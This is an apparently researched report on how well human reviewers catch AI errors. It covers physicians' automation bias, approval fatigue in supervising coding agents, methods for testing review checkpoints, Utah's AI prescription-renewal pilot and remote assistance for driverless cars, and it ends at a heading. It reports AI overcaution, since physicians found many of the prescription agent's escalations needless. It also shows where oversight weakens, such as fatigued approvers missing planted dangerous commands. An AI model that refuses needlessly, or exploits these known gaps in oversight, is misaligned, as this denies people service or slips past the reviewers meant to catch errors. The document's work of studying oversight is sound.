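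That average includes the three cases without planted errors. If the errors affected scores only on the other three, they lowered those scores by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues that comes closer to what an approver does. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the flawed replies, so *d* was about a third. Only one physician corrected all four, yet 90% of the group called the drafts trustworthy.

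### Doctors as users and as reviewers

AI often makes doctors more accurate, even though they sometimes follow its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions on skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

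This result supports giving doctors the AI, but it doesn't show that they review it well, because that requires a comparison with the AI working alone. Based on the study's counts, the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *d* was 34%. In the 644 decisions where the AI was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67, mostly because they kept their own wrong answer, so *f* was about 10%. Their final error rate was 17.4%, so if they had had the last word, their review would have added almost five errors per hundred decisions.

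A stronger AI would widen the gap unless the physicians changed how they used it. GPT-5 with the same retrieval system answered 93% of a larger set of these questions correctly. If *d* and *f* stayed the same, physician review would raise its error rate from 7% to about 14%.

In other trials, AI alone also scored higher than physicians who used it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 American physicians on difficult written cases. The physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% to 85% with a version of GPT-4 built for collaboration. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%, though its lead over the assisted physicians could have been due to chance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an earlier trial in which physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

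These tests all used written cases, which give the AI and the doctor the same information. In a clinic, a doctor may also know that a patient has stopped taking her tablets or looks much sicker than her record suggests. This knowledge should raise *d* and lower *f*, but a doctor who approves renewals from a screen without seeing the patient doesn't have it.

### When reviewers keep their own judgement

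Some studies found little sign that doctors follow AI blindly. The largest, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two Chinese hospitals. In two of the three groups, a chatbot interviewed the patients first and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. Their notes on these patients were statistically indistinguishable from their notes on patients without a report, so the study found no evidence that they copied the AI's conclusions.

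The trial is valuable because it took place in real clinics, but it provides little evidence about *d*. The researchers planted no errors, and the reports disagreed with the specialists' notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. Specialists who ignored the reports would also have written unchanged notes.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Correct advice fixed only 29 wrong judgements, so the AI did slightly more harm than good.

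A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same error without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 simulated consultations with 13 Spanish family doctors, about half of the consultations with an AI assistant. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, because hard cases mislead both doctors and AI. The 17-point difference may be due to over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant. The assistant still raised overall accuracy by 12.3 points. Someone from the company that makes the assistant co-wrote the paper.

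Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was present when the patient spoke can spot a wrong word by reading the note. Omissions are harder to catch because the clinician has to remember what is missing.

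The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. No single value of *d* from these studies applies to every reviewer, so a company has to measure *d* for its own reviewers.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation could help a reviewer check an AI's answer, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether the AI's cited sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong and they saw no support, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they believed a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. A citation on the right subject can be mistaken for evidence. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations, so the study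 cannot show that the citations caused the difference.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared different kinds of explanation. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. A control group had no AI, and the other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats:

| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
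|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall results. The researchers conclude that it helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures only partly support this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Much of the benefit probably came from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more readily, and the AI was also right slightly more often in this format. The list of five gave the worst results, perhaps because it looked like a careful doctor's work.

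According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a payment agent explains that an invoice matches purchase order 4471, the reviewer can check by opening the order, but if the explanation is that the supplier appears reputable, the reviewer has to investigate the supplier or accept the claim unchecked.

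### Approval fatigue

The participants in these medical studies made at most a few dozen decisions each. People who supervise agents may face hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. They then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The load on a reviewer is easy to calculate:

*requests per reviewer-hour = agents × requests per agent per hour ÷ reviewers*

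If one person supervises six agents and each requests approval 15 times an hour, the person has 40 seconds for each of the 90 requests. If a proper check takes two minutes, one person can do only 30 an hour, so the company needs three reviewers. Medical drafts take longer. In a simulation reported in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note, a rate of about 13 an hour.

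The largest test of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company replaced most approval requests in its coding agent with an automated check. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

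The testers may have been less careful than people at work, because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But ordinary users of the same product approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent asks them to approve. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but they show that people engage when a request is infrequent and concerns something they care about.

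The supervisor of six agents will receive the fiftieth request after 33 minutes. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, and the supervisor from then on catches 5% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did late in their sessions, then about 20 dangerous requests will arrive among the 20,000 that the supervisor reviews in around 30 working days. The supervisor will stop about one of them and approve the other 19.

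*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that failures of user approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine even though the file can contain any code.

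Reducing the number of requests would help more than telling people to concentrate. If a gate can settle four fifths of the supervisor's 90 hourly requests by rule, the supervisor has more than three minutes for each of the remaining 18. Employers also have a financial reason to reduce requests. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

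### How to test a checkpoint

Reviewers' assessments of their own work do not show whether they catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with an AI agent, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as looking for evidence beyond the agent's own report. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed a defect that the researchers had planted. Biro's physicians had high perceived oversight but little effective oversight.

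**Planted errors** measure *d* directly. The organisation inserts proposals that it knows to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers stop. The software must block a planted case afterwards even if the reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's test, where approval ran nothing dangerous. The number of planted cases matters, because the margin of error is roughly:

*margin = 2 × √(d(1 − d) / number of planted errors)*

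If reviewers catch half of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If they catch five of ten, it could be from about 20% to 80%. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, including omissions, and be rare. Reviewers look harder when they expect an error in every second case than when they see one a week, so a test with many errors may make the checkpoint seem better than it is.

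Time per case can reveal reviews that are too short to be adequate, but a long review isn't necessarily a good one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for competent human review, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available and the time a competent reviewer needs. If checking a kidney result takes a minute and the median review takes eight seconds, most reviews are too short to include that check. A reviewer who spends three minutes on a case may still be reading only the agent's summary. The paper also recommends periodically testing whether reviewers can find faults unaided, since that ability may fade with disuse.

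**Override rates** are the easiest measure to collect, because the software already records them, but they are also the easiest to misread. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 2% of its proposals. The reviewer in the formula's example has almost the same override rate, 1.98%, but half of those overrides are wrong, so the error rate stays the same. A rate near zero can mean that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking its proposals. High agreement figures, such as those from Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, are ambiguous in the same way.

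*Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. To interpret the override rate, the organisation needs an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong, for instance from experts who examine a random sample of its proposals without time pressure.

The most important question about human approval is whether it leads to fewer errors than no review. This can be measured without putting anyone at risk if the software saves the AI's original proposals, because experts can then compare them with the final decisions. They only have to examine the overrides, since an approval leaves the proposal unchanged. Suppose doctors review 10,000 prescription renewals proposed by an AI and override 200. A panel that does not know which version came from the AI finds that 120 overrides corrected an error and 80 introduced one.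 Review has removed a net 40 errors. At three minutes a case, it took 500 hours, or 12.5 hours for each net error removed.

Whether that is a good use of doctors' time depends on how much harm the 40 errors would have caused. The comparison also omits some benefits of a checkpoint. According to the Business Times piece, a bank may need one for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

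### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who commit to a decision before seeing the AI's answer can compare it with their own. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Deciding first also makes testing easier, because the software can record how often the reviewer and the AI independently disagree.

Newer results are less encouraging about having people judge before they see the AI's opinion. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and the others 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. This makes sense if the AI is usually right, since a person who has already committed to a wrong answer may defend it. The trial did not plant errors, so it is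 better evidence of how physicians accept good advice than of how they reject bad advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians judged first but still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

The reviewer's answer can also influence the AI's. In Everett's trial, physicians who judged the case before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into it. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. Software can prevent this by saving the AI's answer before giving it the reviewer's.

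Judging first also loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, because the reviewer does the whole task. A clinic could require judging first only for dangerous drugs, or ask for just one important judgement. For example, before showing a proposed dose, the software could display the latest kidney result and prompt the doctor to enter the dose it allows.

### Showing uncertainty

Flagging the proposals most likely to be wrong could help a reviewer with limited time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested this with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation.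 The traffic light was based on ratings from three models from other families. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general warning about accuracy. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they all make the same mistake, the light turns green beside a wrong answer, and the reviewer may trust that answer more than without a light, as Chanda's physicians seemed to do with misleading citations. A test of such a display should therefore separately count the errors reviewers catch under a green light.

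### Sending only selected cases

Instead of marking doubtful cases, the system can send only those to the reviewer. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 renewals and gets 20 wrong. It flags 100 of them as doubtful, and these contain 14 of the errors. With the same reviewer as before, who catches half of the errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs:

| Cases reviewed | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
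| All 1,000 | 19.8 |
| The 100 flagged cases | 13.9 |

Reviewing a tenth of the cases removes, on balance, about 30 times as many errors as reviewing all of them, because the reviewer sees far fewer correct outputs that they could change by mistake. The reviewer can also spend longer on each case, which may raise *d*. If *d* rises from 50% to 70%, 11 errors remain.

The gain depends on how well the agent identifies its doubtful cases, which is a separate ability from accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would miss this difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases.

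Breast screening provides the best evidence that selecting cases for closer human review can work. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, an AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram, while the comparison group received the standard two readings. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported group had 44% less reading work and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group, which suggests that radiologists did not miss more of them despite doing fewer readings. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial does not show that low-risk cases can go without a human reader.

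In the renewal example, 900 cases go ahead without human approval. They contain six errors that the agent did not flag as doubtful, and a better approval screen would not catch them. The clinic can find these errors only by checking some of the cases that the agent classified as safe.

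## From full review to sampling: Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent run by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. At first, a physician must approve every renewal. The plan is to phase out this requirement until physicians check only a random sample of renewals after the pharmacy has received them.

State law normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed prescribers. Utah agreed not to enforce some of its rules against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

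### How a renewal works

Under the agreement, a renewal takes five steps:

1. The patient opens a free account, learns that they are dealing with an AI system, and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a physician.
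4. The agent asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent tests and changes in health.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the agent sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician.

The agent may renew only drugs on an approved list of about 190, which includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes injected drugs and controlled substances such as opioids. Patients can renew only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

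The agent must escalate to a physician when it finds conflicting information, a complicated case or signs that the drug is causing harm. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can also refer a renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians, and they can identify the AI's renewals by a label.

### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals that physicians review | When they review them |
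|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5% to 10% each month | Afterwards |

Physicians lose the most control between phases one and two, although they still review every renewal. In phase one the agent cannot act until a physician agrees. In phase two the physician reviews the renewal after the agent has acted, and has to contact the pharmacy or the patient to correct a mistake. A review within a few days is probably soon enough for most drugs on the list. In phase three a monthly review may come too late even for the renewals in the sample, because a patient with a 30-day supply may already have taken the last tablet.

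Physicians would still review many cases in phase three. In the pilot's first months, the agent escalated 28% of requests. At that rate, 10,000 requests would produce 2,800 escalations and 7,200 renewals, and a 5% sample of the renewals would add 360 cases. Physicians would review 3,160 cases instead of 10,000. The agent would have escalated nearly nine in ten of those 3,160, so patients' safety would depend heavily on whether it escalates the right cases.

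One of the company's founders described the phases differently, telling Fortune (2026) that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then a random 10%. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug, so phase one could end before anyone had reviewed a renewal of some drugs. The drug list has at least nine categories, so reviewing 250 renewals in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews, but moving straight to a 10% sample would skip the full review in phase two.

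The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It is unclear whether the pilot has since moved to phase two or whether the state has extended the agreement, whose original 12-month term ended in October 2026.

### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overcautious. Per thousand requests, that comes to:

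| AI's decision | Physician's judgement | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 655 |
| Renew | More information needed | 65 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation overcautious | 87 |

The AI distinguished between cases. Assuming physicians would have renewed the 87 requests the AI escalated overcautiously, they considered about 742 of the thousand requests suitable for renewal. A program that renewed everything would then have matched their judgement 74% of the time, well below the AI's 91%.

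Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If it contained 200 requests, for example, the 91% would be based on 144 recommendations and have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The reviewers were physicians employed by Doctronic, which needs good results to reach the next phase. The state has started an independent review.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. If approval by either physician counts, the share of renewals judged appropriate rises from 91% to 97%. But this procedure could only raise the figure, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. If a second physician had questioned 5% of those, only about 86% of the recommendations would have had the support of both. Even when either physician's approval is enough, about 22 renewals per thousand requests had neither physician's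 support.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Because a physician had to approve every renewal, this record reflects the AI and physicians working together and is weaker evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

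### Why agreement is not proof

Suppose a woman has taken metformin for diabetes for six years. Her kidneys have recently begun to fail, which can make her usual dose dangerous, but she feels well and tells the AI agent that nothing has changed. Surescripts shows that she collects her tablets on time. The agent recommends renewal, and a physician who reads its notes agrees. Both are wrong because neither has seen her kidney test result, which is in a hospital's records.

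The reviewers in Utah used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Their agreement with the AI shows that it drew reasonable conclusions from that information, but not that the information was complete. Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rate if reviewers see the AI's recommendation before they decide.

The State of Utah told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Some disagreement with the AI is therefore to be expected, but the comparison does not show that the renewals are safe, because two doctors can share a habit of renewing metformin without a recent kidney test. The American College of Physicians similarly argued in a June letter that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

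A better test would compare the AI's decisions with those of physicians who have the patient's full record and have not seen the AI's answer. The state could also follow patients for several months to see how many had side effects, went to hospital or stopped taking their tablets. The Office was measuring safety first and had left most measures of benefit for later phases.

### What 250 renewals can show

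Suppose that phase one ends without a single serious error in 250 renewals. The AI's true error rate could still be well above zero, because a run of 250 good renewals may be partly luck. If each renewal has the same chance *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat an error rate as plausible if it would produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate therefore solves:

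*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n*

For 250 renewals, the answer is about 1.2%. Longer clean runs rule out lower rates:

| Renewals without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The second row corresponds to a clean record through phases one and two. That record would be decent evidence that serious errors are uncommon, but a service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a month could still make 24 serious errors a month.

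The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. In Biro's simulation, physicians corrected only about a third of the flawed drafts. If Utah's reviewers did no better, 250 renewals with no serious errors found would be consistent with a serious error rate of 3.6%, or 360 in 10,000.

It also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250. People who try a new AI service in its first months may be younger, healthier or better at describing their symptoms than those who come later. A few common drugs probably also account for most of the early renewals, so a run without errors is weak evidence of safety for the other drugs on the list.

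### What a monthly sample can miss

Phase three depends on sampling. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 renewals in a month and one in a thousand contains a serious error, so there are about ten. Physicians review 5%, or 500. The chance that their sample contains at least one of the errors is:

*1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%*

In most months, then, the reviewers would find nothing, and the report to the state would show no serious errors. If they overlooked half of the errors in front of them, the chance of finding any in a given month would fall to 22%. If they caught every error in a 10% sample, the chance would be 63%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, they would need about 3,000 reviews, which would take six months at 500 a month, and about 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal by then.

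Sampling detects common faults much better than rare ones. If one renewal in a hundred were wrong, a sample of 500 would almost certainly reveal it. But if a software update doubled the rate of serious errors from one to two in a thousand, the expected number in the sample would rise from 0.5 to 1, and nobody could reliably notice that from a single month's results.

Physicians can find more errors with the same number of reviews if they focus on riskier drugs. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners and these contain five of the ten errors. A random 5% sample includes about 25 of these renewals. If physicians instead use 300 of their 500 reviews on blood thinners, they have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one of those five errors. They should still choose the other 200 at random, because the next problem may be in a drug that nobody considers risky. The agreement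 calls for a "structured sampling approach" but does not specify one.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board wrote that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live.

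The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials wrote that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Officials could also change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe.

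That was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it did not answer the board's objection to renewals without a physician, because the later phases remove the safeguard the state relied on. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned in May that human review would become episodic rather than continuous. In July the company still expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*.

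Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told KSL that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed. He worries particularly about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, though he does not oppose AI prescribing. At launch, Doctronic's only published study concerned diagnosis in 500 telehealth consultations, not prescription renewals.

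### Renewing without the full record

In a memo on 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed the problem of missing patient information. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but does not reliably show test results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record, or else arrange a free video appointment, before any renewal. It chose a weaker rule that requires Doctronic to recommend these options on the first or second visit and ask patients who decline why.

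Its main argument was that people already renew prescriptions with little information. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency supply based on dispensing records alone, telehealth doctors often treat patients whose records they cannot see, and busy clinics approve queues of requests without much checking. A strict rule would hold the AI to a standard that these services do not meet. It would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

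The comparison has limits, some of which the memo concedes. A pharmacist who gives an emergency supply may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing records matter most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the agent handles.

The Office also reasoned that a full record would add little because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, which names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a drug on the list. The memo also proposes that patients taking certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file before a renewal, and that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, have a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

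Doctors have nevertheless influenced the rules on what the agent may do. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the list, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and Utah has since removed it. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the Office proposed questions about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. It also proposed limiting the first supply to 30 days and requiring a physician's visit at about day 90. Each such rule applies to every future renewal of the drug, so it can protect more patients than a reviewer who spots a bleeding risk in a single case.

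### Access, liability and scope creep

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello (2026) takes the case for access seriously. She describes patients who cannot easily reach or afford a doctor, and doctors who handle renewal requests by email without pay. Many long-term prescriptions change little over the years. She concludes that the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than outright dismissal.

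A renewal service can also prevent harm, because patients who run out of tablets may have strokes or relapse into depression. The state's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking medication as prescribed. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in obtaining a prescription, a figure that includes patients who cannot afford the drug. A renewal agent does not make the drug cheaper, so it can help with only part of that 30%.

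The benefit depends on what each patient would have done otherwise. Someone without a doctor might have gone without tablets, and a renewal based on incomplete information is probably better than that. For someone who would have seen their own doctor, the agent replaces an appointment at which the doctor might have noticed a problem. Utah could learn a good deal by asking patients which group they belong to and reporting errors separately for each.

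Mello worries about what happens if the AI makes a mistake and what happens if it succeeds. TechTarget reports that she finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Although Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, she points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable in such cases. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's memo called for the company to drop both provisions for AI renewals.

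She also warns of scope creep, in which a state or hospital approves one use of AI that soon grows into a much larger one. Doctronic hopes to add injected drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz said the company could also tune the system to approve more requests, because physicians had found many of its escalations overcautious. The Office wrote that it was in no rush for that to happen.

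Each such change makes the earlier evidence less relevant. Suppose Doctronic adjusts the agent to eliminate the 87 overcautious escalations per thousand requests, but the agent also stops making a tenth of the 193 appropriate ones. About 19 more patients per thousand would then receive a renewal that a physician should have considered first. The 250 reviews in phase one would not reveal this, because they tested the more cautious version. The agreement provides for regular updates but does not require Doctronic to return to an earlier phase after one.

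### Pass marks and a way back

Utah's phases are an example of graduated autonomy, which means giving an AI system more independence in steps, as evidence accumulates that it can use that independence safely. The term also appears in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research. This approach depends on deciding in advance what evidence is enough. Doctronic's agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that the company must reach.

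Utah was more specific in its next agreement, with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives anything, and must agree with more than 98% of Legion's decisions. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and must agree with more than 99%. Legion moves to monthly random samples only after meeting both thresholds. Its AI may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or other controlled drugs, and it must refer a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

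Doctronic's early agreement rate, whether 91% or 97%, would fail Legion's first test, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, although the two companies may count agreement differently. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still have about a 13% chance of passing, which is tolerable because a second test follows. A greater danger is that reviewers who work for the company would be under pressure to agree, since a fifth disagreement would hold up the whole programme, whereas independent reviewers would not face that pressure.

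By October, Utah also had pilots with the companies Nolla and August, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

Graduated autonomy also needs a rule for returning an agent to closer review. Suppose the state ruled that two serious errors in a monthly sample of 500 would return an agent to full review. If the true error rate were one in a hundred, the rule would trigger in 96% of months. At one in a thousand, it would trigger in 9%, so a fairly safe agent would return to full review unnecessarily about once a year. The state can already cancel Doctronic's pilot at any time, but without such a rule, officials would have to argue over whether two errors were bad luck while the agent kept renewing prescriptions.

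## Remote human assistance for driverless vehicles

Like Utah's prescription agent, a robotaxi refers difficult cases to a person. It may need a response much sooner, because it could be stopped in a traffic lane, while a prescription can sit in a queue for a day. Companies that run driverless vehicles therefore employ remote assistants, who view the scene through the vehicle's cameras and send back information or advice.

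### From request to answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox replied with some detail about the work but withheld many of the numbers.

A Waymo car sends a request for help when it encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when its software could carry on without help. The system passes the request to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether anyone is still in the car, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The assistant replies, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any car.

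Remote assistants see different things at different companies. At Zoox, they see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and they see what the vehicle plans to do next. Motional gives its assistants feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but no view of the cabin. If unusual traffic controls block a pickup area, for example, a Motional car stops and proposes a plan, and the assistant approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage.

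The car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout, and can reject the assistant's advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

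Waymo's assistants do not watch cars continuously, so they are not on the loop in the usual sense. They can help only with problems the car's software recognises. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that error does not itself trigger a request for help.

### Advice and remote driving

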